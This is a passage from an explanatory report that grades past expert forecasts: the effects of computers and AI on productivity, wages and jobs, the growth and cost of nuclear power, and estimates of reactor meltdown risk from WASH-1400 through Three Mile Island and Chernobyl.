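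They then raised their estimates several times. The White House economists had moved to 2.3% by 2001. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University, who had argued that computers were doing little for most of the economy, put the trend at 1.85% in 1999, 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003. Nordhaus found the same pattern of small steps in one direction in economic forecasts generally. But growth slowed again, to 1.4% a year between 2005 and 2018, so Gordon's 1999 estimate was closer to the actual rate than his 2003 estimate.

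Computers did cause much of the boom. Anderson and Kliesen report that two leading studies credited about three-fifths of the acceleration to firms giving each worker more equipment, and about 80% of that to computers, software and communications gear. The studies credited half of the remainder to advances in making these products, chiefly semiconductors. Together, these contributions account for roughly two-thirds of the acceleration (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5). Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics say they cannot fully explain the slowdown after 2005, which the Bureau calls the most profound economic mystery of the period.

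### Do computers favour the skilled?

Other economists looked for the effect of computers in people's pay. American college graduates earned less of a premium over high-school graduates at the end of the 1970s than at the start, and then the premium rose steeply in the 1980s, even though the supply of graduates kept growing. In 1992 Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy explained both movements with one equation, which they fitted to data from 1963 to 1987:

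ln(college wage ÷ high-school wage) = constant + 0.033 × year − 0.71 × ln(college labour ÷ high-school labour)

The middle term means that growing demand for graduates would raise the premium by about 3.3% a year if supply stayed level, and the last term means that extra graduates hold it down. If the supply of college labour grows 5% a year faster than that of high-school labour, the premium falls by about 0.25% a year (3.3 − 0.71 × 5). If supply grows only 2.5% faster, the premium rises by about 1.5% a year. Supply grew quickly in the 1970s, when the baby boomers left college, and more slowly in the 1980s.

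The equation does not measure computer use. The 3.3% is a steady trend, and economists called its supposed cause skill-biased technological change, meaning technology that raises the value of educated workers more than that of others. *Long Run Changes in US Wage Structure* (Goldin and Katz, 2012) applies the same idea to a much longer period, with technology raising the demand for skill and the spread of schooling raising the supply. In 1993 Alan Krueger found that Americans who used a computer at work earned 10% to 15% more than similar workers who did not, which seemed to be more direct evidence. But in 1997 John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found in German data that workers who used pencils, or who sat down at work, earned premiums of about the same size. Better-paid people tend to have desk jobs, where employers had put the computers, so the computer premium does not show that computers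 raised pay.

Card and DiNardo (2002), in *Skill Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality*, made the broader case against the theory. Their main objection was that wage inequality rose fast in the early 1980s, when few offices had personal computers, and levelled off in the 1990s, when computers were spreading and improving faster than ever. They thought the falling real value of the minimum wage explained a good deal of the early rise. The theory also did not explain why women's pay gained on men's, or why the college premium rose so much more for young graduates than for older ones.

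Katz and Murphy's equation had a similar problem. When economists extended it beyond 1987, it predicted the college premium well for about five years, then predicted a much faster rise than occurred. The 3.3% trend in demand for skill may have slowed, but a theory that lets the trend change to fit the data no longer predicts very much.

### Routine work

In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane asked what computers do rather than whom they help. A computer of that time followed explicit rules, so it could replace people in any task that a programmer could write down step by step. People in the middle of the pay scale did much of that work, such as keeping accounts, sorting records or repeating one operation on an assembly line. Computers made scientists and managers more productive by giving them cheap information. They had little direct effect on cleaners or care workers, whose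 jobs require little formal education but a great deal of seeing, moving and talking that nobody knew how to reduce to rules.

Autor, Levy and Murnane used government descriptions of occupations to track changes in tasks from 1960 to 1998. Routine work declined most in the industries that adopted computers fastest, and it declined even among workers with the same education and within individual occupations. They estimated that these shifts could explain 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998, so the new account kept most of what the older theory explained. It also fitted the 1990s, when employment and pay in the United States and Britain grew faster in high-paid and low-paid jobs than in the middle. A simple shift in demand from less educated to more educated workers would not produce that pattern.

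Simon had foreseen part of this in 1960, when he remarked on rough surroundings and face-to-face services. But the routine-task theory also contained a technological forecast, because it depended on what nobody could yet program. Autor, Levy and Murnane listed truck driving as a task that computers had little chance of taking over. Seven years later, Google announced that its cars had driven themselves on public roads in California.

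### The 47% and the 9%

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University cited driverless cars as one reason to redraw the line between the work of people and the work of machines. They concluded that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. Newspapers often reported this as a forecast that machines would take nearly half of all jobs.

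Frey and Osborne first went through descriptions of 70 occupations with a group of machine-learning researchers and judged whether each could be fully automated, given enough data and the best equipment then in existence. They chose nine measures from a government database of occupations that they thought captured what was still hard to automate, including manual dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. They fitted a statistical model to the 70 judgements using these measures, then used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. The estimate was 99% for telemarketers and under 1% for recreational therapists. Finally, they added up the workers in all occupations with a probability above 70%.

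The 47% figure is the share of workers in occupations with an estimated probability of automation above 70%, so an occupation at 71% counts in full and one at 69% doesn't count at all. The probabilities describe whether machines could do the job. Frey and Osborne said explicitly that they were not estimating how many jobs would be lost, which depends on wages, regulation and public resistance. The same researchers judged all 70 example occupations, and the estimates for the rest depended on those judgments, so a shared mistake about what machines could do would have affected the whole list.

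Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, writing for the OECD in 2016, objected that Frey and Osborne had treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation. But in a large international survey that asked individuals about their work, only about a quarter of such clerks could do their jobs without working in a group or dealing with people face to face. Arntz and her colleagues estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities related to individual workers' tasks, then recalculated the risk for each person. They found that only 9% of American jobs were above the same 70% cut-off.

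The fall from 47% to 9% came mostly from accounting for the variety within occupations, and partly from the 70% cut-off. It did not come from better information about machines, since Arntz and her colleagues took their technical judgements from Frey and Osborne. Individual estimates based on many small differences tend to bunch in the middle of the range, so few of them exceed 70%. A clerk with a 60% risk is left out of the headline figure, though that risk is still substantial. Two careful teams using the same opinions about technology reached answers that differ by a factor of five, which suggests treating either study as a rough ranking of jobs and ignoring the exact size of its figure.

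As a ranking of occupations by automation risk, Frey and Osborne's list has done fairly well. In a 2021 OECD study of 21 countries, Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez found that employment grew by about 6% between 2012 and 2019 in high-risk occupations and by about 18% in low-risk ones. Countries with more high-risk jobs did not have weaker employment overall. In the United States, employers had about 20 million more people on their payrolls in 2019 than in 2010. The two decades that Frey and Osborne allowed end in 2033, but halfway through, jobs at risk had mostly grown slowly and showed no sign of disappearing wholesale. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), their list is still the standard starting point for deciding which occupations automation threatens.

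### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said that people "should stop training radiologists now" because he thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Researchers expect the supply to grow by another quarter by 2055 and the shortage to continue.

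The headcount is a weaker test than it looks, because an American doctor takes about five years after medical school to qualify as a radiologist. If every student had followed Hinton's advice in 2016, the total would hardly have changed by 2021. The shortage is better evidence, because hospitals would not be short of radiologists if software had been doing most of their work. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Reading scans is one part of the job, which is close to the objection Arntz had raised about bookkeepers. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, decide which scans to take, carry out procedures and accept legal responsibility for the result. Faster reading can also make scans cheaper and lead doctors to order more of them.

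### What economists expect from AI

Forecasts of AI's economic effects vary widely, and the most cautious well-known one comes from Daron Acemoglu of MIT. In 2024 he estimated that AI could affect tasks making up about 20% of the work in the American economy. Firms would find it profitable to use AI in about 23% of those tasks within ten years, so AI would reach about 4.6% of all work. In those tasks it would save about 27% of labour costs, or about 14.4% of total costs, since labour makes up a little over half of the total. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade, or roughly 0.07 percentage points a year.

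Every link in that chain is open to argument. Karger and colleagues cite Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who estimated gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year by making different assumptions about adoption and about how many tasks firms could profitably automate. The top of that range is nearly twenty times Acemoglu's figure. Some economists go further and think that AI able to do research as well as ordinary production could make growth feed on itself. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give "explosive" growth about an even chance by 2100, if anyone builds AI that can broadly replace human labour. Acemoglu's chain cannot produce that result, because it takes today's tasks as given and leaves out new ideas. The two sides differ partly over economics and partly because they assume AI with different abilities.

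Economists as a group were reluctant to make firm predictions. In 2025 the Clark Center asked the same panel that had voted on trade with China whether AI would substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. Most agreed that productivity would rise but were unsure by how much. Company leaders were less hesitant. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within five years.

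Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected numerical forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions) and 401 members of the public. To separate opinions about AI from opinions about the economy, they described three possible states of AI in 2030 and asked for forecasts under each. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks while matching them on cost and reliability, and robots can help in any home or factory. The researchers reminded respondents that firms might be slow to adopt the available technology.

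| Economists' median forecast | All things considered | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% |

The forecasts in the middle column are somewhat above the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect for the next few years, but they are in line with recent history. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. In that scenario, they expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62% now. Experts in the survey attributed about half of that fall, or some 10 million lost jobs, to AI. AI specialists expected faster growth in the rapid scenario, 5.3% a year by the late 2040s, but forecasts varied more within each group than between groups.

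The economists expected machines better than people at most things to add only about one percentage point to growth, which is strikingly little. They reasoned that firms take years to adopt new technology, that infrastructure shortages get in the way, and that earlier general-purpose inventions, such as electricity, had slow effects. The history so far makes this reasoning plausible, but all of those earlier inventions left a great deal of work that only people could do, and much less remains in this scenario. Karger and colleagues also found that most of the disagreement over long-run outcomes came from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it from different views of how fast AI would improve, so watching AI improve will not settle the argument.

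The sample is also a reason for caution. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147, about 3%, completed the survey. Only two of the economists in the final group came from the list of Nobel laureates and other prominent figures. Participants spent about eight hours on the survey on average, so they had probably thought harder about AI than most of their colleagues. The researchers adjusted the results for experience and region, but no adjustment can recover the opinions of people who never replied.

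Economists' opinion seems to be shifting. They had largely been sceptical that AI would affect employment, according to Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026). According to a press report quoted by the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2026), most still saw little evidence of disruption but were starting to take seriously the possibility that it could come soon. Nobody can measure how far they have moved, because few gave numbers before. Later researchers will be able to compare their results with the survey by Karger and colleagues.

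### The data so far

The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers since generative AI came into wide use. Experienced workers in the same occupations were mostly unaffected. Like the studies of towns exposed to Chinese imports, this study compares groups, so it cannot show how many jobs were lost nationally. The cause is also disputed. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar fall among young workers in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI than at firms that had not, which suggests that something other than AI may have been responsible.

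National figures show much less disruption. In the third quarter of 2025, American output per hour was about 2% higher than a year earlier, close to its average growth since the Second World War, and at the end of that year unemployment was about 4.4%. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened, and found that there were still no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026. Most forecasters had expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did, but they were right that the economy would carry on much as before.

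Labour's share of income, the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits, gives more cause for concern. In American business outside farming, it fell to about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. Acemoglu expects AI to reduce labour's share even if total output grows only a little. But the share had been declining since about 2000, long before generative AI, and economists have offered other explanations, including trade and the growing power of a few large firms.

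## Nuclear power: how much would be built, and at what cost

Predictions about nuclear power go back to the 1950s and are easier to check than predictions about jobs and wages. A large reactor has a capacity of about one gigawatt (GW). Many of the forecasts came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear agency, which promotes nuclear power and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

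### Forecasts for 1980 and 2000

*Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* (Goodman and Krymm, 1975) collected twelve years of forecasts of U.S. nuclear capacity in 1980. Actual capacity that year was about 52 GW.

| Year of forecast | Forecast for 1980 (GW) | Change from previous forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 | – | −12 |
| 1964 | 75 | +35 | +23 |
| 1966 | 95 | +20 | +43 |
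| 1967 | 145 | +50 | +93 |
| 1970 | 150 | +5 | +98 |
| 1971 | 151 | +1 | +99 |
| 1972 | 132 | −19 | +80 |
| 1974 | 102 | −30 | +50 |

The oldest forecast was the most accurate. The forecasts rose over the next nine years to nearly three times the outcome, then began to fall. Even the 1974 forecast, made only six years ahead, was almost double the outcome. That is surprising, because reactors took so long to plan and build that utilities had already ordered nearly every one that could open by 1980, and the main uncertainty was how many would be late or cancelled. Goodman and Krymm do not name the forecasters, so some of the change may come from comparing different people's forecasts.

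The largest jump, in 1967, followed a rush of orders. Utilities around the world ordered 14 reactors in 1965, 23 in 1966 and 33 in 1967, according to Krymm and Charpentier in *Nuclear Power Development*. General Electric and Westinghouse had helped start the rush by selling about a dozen American plants at fixed prices, and lost heavily on them. The orders partly reflected this gamble, although they looked like proof that nuclear power was cheap.

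Forecasts of world capacity in 2000 were much further out. The actual total was about 350 GW.

| Year of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast for 2000 (GW) | Multiple of the actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | US Atomic Energy Commission | 2,450 to 3,950 | 7 to 11 |
| 1974 | IAEA | 3,600 (most likely), 5,300 (maximum) | 10 to 15 |
| 1980 | Krymm and Charpentier | 1,030 to 1,650 | 3 to 5 |
| 1996 | IAEA | 367 to 375 | 1.05 to 1.07 |

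Critics often quote the IAEA's 1974 forecast as about 4,450 or 4,500 GW, and the environmental news site edie used the higher figure in 1999. The number is probably the midpoint of the IAEA's two estimates. Quoting it is a little unfair, because the maximum was a hypothetical case in which countries removed every obstacle specific to nuclear power within ten years. But the IAEA's "most likely" figure was still ten times too high, and the US Atomic Energy Commission's lowest estimate was seven times too high.

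By 1980 the forecast for 2000 had fallen by at least 1,950 GW, more than five times the capacity the world actually had in 2000. By 1996 it had fallen by at least another 655 GW. *Nuclear power beyond Chernobyl* (Juhn and Kupitz, 1996) reported the final range, which was narrow because every reactor due to open by 2000 was already under construction. Actual capacity was still 17 GW below the bottom of that range.

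Goodman and Krymm calculated that 3,600 GW of capacity would nearly exhaust the known reserves of reasonably cheap uranium by 1990. They therefore expected that by 2000 there would be 856 GW of breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use, but only a handful ever ran. The supposed uranium shortage was one of the main arguments for spending public money on breeders.

### Why so few reactors were built

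Forecasters in the 1960s and early 1970s usually started with the demand for electricity, which had grown by 7% to 8% a year in industrial countries since the Second World War. Most expected that growth to continue until the end of the century. Over 25 years, demand grows sixfold at 7.5% a year but by less than two-thirds at 2%.

In 1973, French planners expected the country to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used 430. Other countries cancelled reactors when demand fell short, but France's state utility cancelled none, and France came closer than most countries to building what it had planned. Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear power, points out that the country ended up with more nuclear capacity than it needed.

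When the price of oil quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, many forecasters thought this would help nuclear power. Goodman and Krymm estimated that fuel would cost 4 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour at a nuclear plant and 16 at an oil-fired one. A nuclear plant running 65% of the time would save about $70 a year for each kilowatt of capacity, enough to repay its higher building cost within three or four years. On that reasoning, almost every large new power station after 1980 should have been nuclear. But expensive oil also slowed the growth in demand, and inflation and high interest rates made it harder to borrow for plants that cost a great deal before they earned anything. Goodman and Krymm listed finance, regulation and public opposition as obstacles, but their central forecast for 2000 was still 3,600 GW of nuclear capacity.

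Reactor orders fell from 52 in 1974 to nine in 1978. Krymm and Charpentier thought neither economics nor technical trouble could explain this, and blamed "human and political factors". They had some reason to, since Austria had finished a plant that its voters then refused to let run. But they treated public opposition as a failure of rationality that might soon pass, rather than something forecasters had to predict. They also underrated the economic problem, as US construction costs were by then rising fast.

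Some forecasters also stood to benefit from high forecasts. Marvel and May observe in *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy* that people can use forecasts of fast-growing demand to argue for new power plants. The IAEA's method encouraged optimism because it relied on governments' targets. For the Soviet Union, the agency extrapolated from the past relationship between the Soviet and American programmes, so any overestimate in the American forecast carried over to the Soviet one.

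### What the plants cost

The best-known cost forecast came from Lewis Strauss, a former banker who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission. In 1954 he told a meeting of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter", meaning that utilities would not need to measure how much each home used, though they might still charge a flat fee. He did not say what kind of reactor he had in mind. His son later said he meant nuclear fusion, then the subject of secret research, but Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found nothing in Strauss's papers to support this. Marvel and May remark that the forecast would hardly be more accurate if he had meant fusion. It was one official's hope, and most engineers in the industry were aiming only to match the price of electricity from coal.

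The estimates that utilities made when they started building are a better test. In 1986 the US government's Energy Information Administration (EIA) compared these estimates with the final costs of 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. After adjusting for inflation and leaving out interest, the average overrun was 207%, so the plants cost about three times what the utilities had expected. The overrun rose from 109% for reactors begun in 1966 and 1967 to 281% for those begun in 1974 and 1975. Utilities roughly doubled their estimates between the two groups, but actual costs nearly quadrupled.

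Utilities had ordered reactors of 1,000 megawatts before anyone had much experience running reactors half that size, and often started building with unfinished designs. Regulators kept adding requirements as they learned about new hazards, especially after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, so builders had to redesign and sometimes replace completed work.

Delays added interest to the cost of a plant even when the work cost no more. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion at the end of each year for five years, borrowing at 8%. It owes about $5.9 billion when the plant opens. If it spreads the same $5 billion evenly over ten years, it owes about $7.2 billion. Economists call the $5 billion the overnight cost because it is what the plant would cost if it were built overnight, with no interest.

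France seemed to have avoided most of these problems. One state utility built 58 similar reactors quickly, under stable regulation. But in 2010 Arnulf Grubler, who studies how technologies spread, estimated from the utility's accounts that the cost per kilowatt had more than tripled in real terms between the early and late reactors. He called this "negative learning by doing", because each generation of plants was more expensive than the last. In 2012 France's national auditors published the actual cost of each plant, which showed that costs had roughly doubled at most. Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque used the auditors' figures and found that costs tended to fall when the same builder repeated the same design. Costs rose mostly when France moved to larger and more complex models.

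In 2016 Jessica Lovering and two colleagues, then connected with the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, published the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs had risen sharply in the United States, but much less in several other countries, and had fallen in South Korea. Lovering and her colleagues concluded that nuclear plants do not inevitably become more expensive over time. Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Grubler replied that overnight costs leave out interest, which accounts for much of the added cost of long delays, and that the data included early experimental and demonstration reactors, which can make later ones look cheap. The Korean figures came from the utility that built the plants.

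The critics are right that overnight costs understate what buyers pay, but that does not show that costs always rise. A builder who repeats one design can hold costs down, and the French data support this too. The dispute is also about how costs changed over time, not whether the forecasts were right. If a country's planners expected costs to double and they did, the forecast was accurate.

### Forecasts that were too low

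By the late 1990s forecasters were instead predicting decline. According to edie, the last 20 American reactors had cost $3 billion to $4 billion each, or $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, compared with $400 to $600 per kilowatt for a new gas-fired plant. The Worldwatch Institute, an environmental group, expected world nuclear capacity to begin a lasting decline by 2002, and the US Department of Energy expected it to halve within two decades. But capacity grew slowly, reaching 393 GW in 2020, counting Japanese reactors that had stood idle for years.

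The Department of Energy's EIA forecast world nuclear capacity in 2020 six times in its yearly outlooks from 2000 to 2005. The forecasts were about 303, 351, 359, 382, 401 and 411 GW, according to the trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International* (2005). The first was 90 GW too low and the last 18 GW too high. All five revisions were upward, which suggests that the EIA was slow to respond to new information. It had assumed that owners would close old reactors at the end of their planned lives, although people in the industry had for several years expected most American plants to seek longer licences. Reactors were also running better. The average reactor produced 67.7% of its maximum output in 1990 and 81.4% in 2005, an improvement equal to building 74 large reactors, according to the IAEA's *Energy, Electricity and Nuclear Power* (2007).

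The industry's own forecast was more accurate. The World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power* reports that the association's predecessor forecast 395 GW for 2020 in its 2000 edition, within 1% of the association's count. The International Energy Agency, which advises mostly rich countries on energy, was 22% too low that year. The association chose this comparison, and would have been less likely to publish an unfavorable one. Still, people with a stake in an industry can know things that outsiders miss, such as how long its machines will last.

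Forecasters were less reliable on the cost of new reactors. In 2005 the EIA expected no new American reactors by 2025, because they would cost more than gas, coal or wind power. It also projected that the United States would add 25 GW by 2025 if costs matched Westinghouse's estimates for its new AP1000 design. American utilities finished only two AP1000s, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, with a combined capacity of about 2.2 GW. The owners had expected to spend about $14 billion and finish in 2017, but the second reactor opened in 2024 and the total came to about $35 billion. Construction had started before the detailed design was complete, factory-made sections arrived late or faulty, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. That year two utilities in South Carolina abandoned a pair of half-built AP1000s after spending about $9 billion.

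The IAEA was also raising its forecasts. In 2007 it projected 447 to 679 GW for 2030 (Live Science, *Nuclear Power Has Bright Future*, 2007), and a year later it projected 473 to 748 GW. The IAEA's *Nuclear's Great Expectations* gave several reasons, including the good performance of existing reactors, higher gas and coal prices, and new plans in China and India. In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Japan then shut all its reactors for safety checks, and Germany closed eight.

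The IAEA's 2008 low case for 2030 is now almost certainly out of reach. At the end of 2024 the world had 377 GW in operation and 64 GW under construction, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections*, plus about 20 GW in suspended reactors. If all of these were running in 2030 and no plants had closed, the total would be about 461 GW, 12 GW below the low case. The IAEA called that case business as usual, but it proved optimistic, partly because good results at old plants are a poor guide to the cost of new ones.

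### The current projection

The IAEA next raised its forecasts in 2021, and has done so every year since. In 2020 it projected between 363 and 715 GW for 2050 (World Nuclear News, *IAEA forecasts doubling of nuclear capacity by 2050 in 'high case'*, 2020). The 2026 range is 641 to 1,045 GW, so the low case has risen by 278 GW and the high case by 330. Operating reactors supply 377 GW, about the same as in 2024. The IAEA attributes the latest increase to worries about energy security since 2022 and to renewed interest from lenders such as the World Bank (Hunt, *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060*, 2026).

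The new edition also includes projections for 2060 for the first time, with a low case of 696 GW and a high case of 1,284 GW. The IAEA presents these as a plausible range without attaching probabilities, so nobody can test their calibration. The low case assumes that present trends continue with few changes in policy, yet it requires 521 GW of new capacity by 2060, or about 15 GW a year. World capacity grew at that rate in the 1970s and 1980s, the fastest two decades on record, but by only about 3 GW a year in the 1990s. The high case requires about 29 GW a year. Even in the low case, 23% of the new capacity comes from small modular reactors, which supply up to 300 MW each. The first few have only recently started up or are still under construction.

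## Nuclear accidents: how likely experts said a meltdown was

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the fragments of split atoms continue to decay. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts, which engineers call a core melt or meltdown. When governments began licensing commercial reactors in the 1950s, none had melted down, so experts had to estimate the chance with no cases to count. Experts surveyed about human extinction from AI face the same difficulty, but for reactors some of the outcomes are now known.

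In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the US Congress that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage if both the emergency cooling and the thick containment building around the reactor failed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The commission conceded that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

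The Atomic Energy Commission wanted a firmer estimate, and in 1972 it put Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, in charge of about 60 people who spent three years and $4 million on the question. The resulting *Reactor Safety Study* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. That is 50 times the 1957 figure, but the experts polled in 1957 were judging a melt in which the containment also failed, so expert opinion had changed by less than a factor of 50.

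### Event trees and fault trees

The team studied two plants that were about to start up: Surry in Virginia, which has a pressurised water reactor, and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which has a boiling water reactor. For each plant it drew event trees, which trace what could happen after something goes wrong. If a large cooling pipe breaks, which the team expected about once in 10,000 reactor-years, the analyst asks whether the electric power works, whether the emergency cooling works, whether the systems that remove radioactive material from the air work, and whether the containment holds. Four yes-or-no questions give 16 possible sequences, but some make no sense. If the power is out, nothing else can run, so the analyst doesn't need to ask the later questions.

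The chance of a sequence of failures is the chance of the first failure multiplied by the chance of each later one. If a pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, the chance of both is 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million per reactor-year.

Emergency cooling systems had failed too rarely for anyone to measure that "one time in 100", so the team estimated it with fault trees, which start with a failed system and work backward to its possible causes. Safety systems need both alternating current for the pumps and direct current for the controls. If each fails one time in 1,000, the chance of losing at least one is about 2 in 1,000. The alternating current fails only if the plant loses both its connection to the grid and its own diesel generators. If the grid connection fails one time in 50 and the generators one time in 20, the chance of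 losing both is 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000.

That multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. If the cause of one grid failure in five also wrecks the generators, the chance of losing both is at least 1 in 250, four times the multiplied figure. Engineers call these common-cause failures, and the team spent much of its time looking for them.

The team extended each tree down to pumps, valves and other parts with known failure rates. Reactors had too few failures in a few hundred reactor-years of operation, so the team also used records from chemical plants and from power stations that burn coal and oil. Specialists then judged how much worse the parts would perform in hot steam and radiation. Data on human error were sparse, so the team relied partly on judgement there too. For most of the failure rates, the top of the range was 10 or 100 times the bottom. A computer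 picked a random value from each range, worked out the total and repeated this many times to produce a range for the total.

The Reactor Safety Study estimated the probability of a meltdown at 6 in 100,000 per reactor-year for Surry and 3 in 100,000 for Peach Bottom, which it rounded to an average of 5 in 100,000, or 1 in 20,000. It concluded that the true figure would almost certainly not exceed 3 in 10,000, or about 1 in 3,300. Large pipe breaks, which had dominated safety debates, accounted for only about a tenth of the meltdown risk. Most of it came from small leaks and from ordinary shutdowns after which the cooling failed.

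The team then applied the results to the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980. The study's executive summary reported that an accident at any of them was about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later conceded in its own history that the summary sounded more certain than the evidence allowed.

### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the Commission asked seven outside experts to review them under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group included past critics and past defenders of the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the tree method sound and recommended that the Commission use it more. The group could not tell whether 1 in 20,000 was too high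 or too low, but they were certain that the study's team had understated its uncertainty, which it gave as a factor of five either way. They did not offer a better range.

One of their examples concerns the control rods that shut a reactor down. The team wanted to estimate the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail, and knew that a single rod failed about one time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, the chance is one in a trillion. If one rod's failure causes the other two to fail one time in 100, it is one in a million. The team had no evidence for anything in between, so it took the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two chances, and got one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, 500 times as much. Lewis and his colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They preferred an estimate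 by the Commission's staff, based on one shutdown system that was found not to work during a test in 659 reactor-years of experience. The staff's estimate of the chance of failure was four or five times the team's figure for the system.

Some of the errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. In 1975 a worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire disabled many of the safety systems, but the operators improvised and kept the core covered with water. Lewis's group thought the team had given too little credit for this kind of improvisation, which would make the team's estimate of the risk too high. The group also doubted the team's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. An error there would make the estimate too low.

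Analysts can never list every possible accident, and any path they miss is in effect given a probability of zero. By 1978 nobody had found a missed path that would double the estimated chance of a meltdown, and some members of the group thought that missed paths could raise it by a small factor at most. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, disagreed, and doubted that anyone could use the method to show with confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than could be proved from operating experience alone, which in 1978 was only several hundred reactor-years without a meltdown.

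The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group critical of nuclear safety standards, complains more broadly that analysts in such risk studies assume plants obey the safety rules, have no design faults and do not deteriorate with age. It points out that plants report violations and design faults every year. Some of this is unfair to Rasmussen's team, which checked a sample of equipment for design faults and raised the failure rates where it found them. The critics also say analysts treat the steel vessel around the core as unbreakable, but the team gave it a one-in-ten-million chance of rupturing each year. The complaint about safety rules is harder to answer, because no one can look up the chance that a plant's managers ignore one.

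The industry thought the estimate was too high. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, by a contractor drawing on earlier work for the utilities' research institute, concluded that the team's figures were most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too narrow. The industry's reviewers therefore agreed with Lewis that the team had understated the uncertainty.

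In January 1979 the Commission's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement accepting the review. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. It kept the method for comparing accident sequences, and told its staff to be wary of any estimate far below what experience could confirm.

### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

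On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after that statement, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island stopped. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Because of misleading instruments, the operators thought there was too much water in the system and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment held and little radiation escaped.

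This was the kind of accident that Rasmussen's team had warned about. The team had listed a relief valve that opens and fails to close among the dangerous failures, and had stressed small leaks and human error. Six months before the accident, Lewis's group had complained that the Commission was neglecting both. Rasmussen's estimate of the overall rate of core melts looks worse. American plants ran for roughly 430 reactor-years between 1969 and 1979, so at his team's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2%. At the team's upper limit it was about 12%.

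In April 1986 operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were running a test with some safety systems switched off when the power surged and the reactor exploded. The reactor was unlike any that Rasmussen's team had studied. It used graphite to sustain the reaction, became unstable at low power and had no American-style containment.

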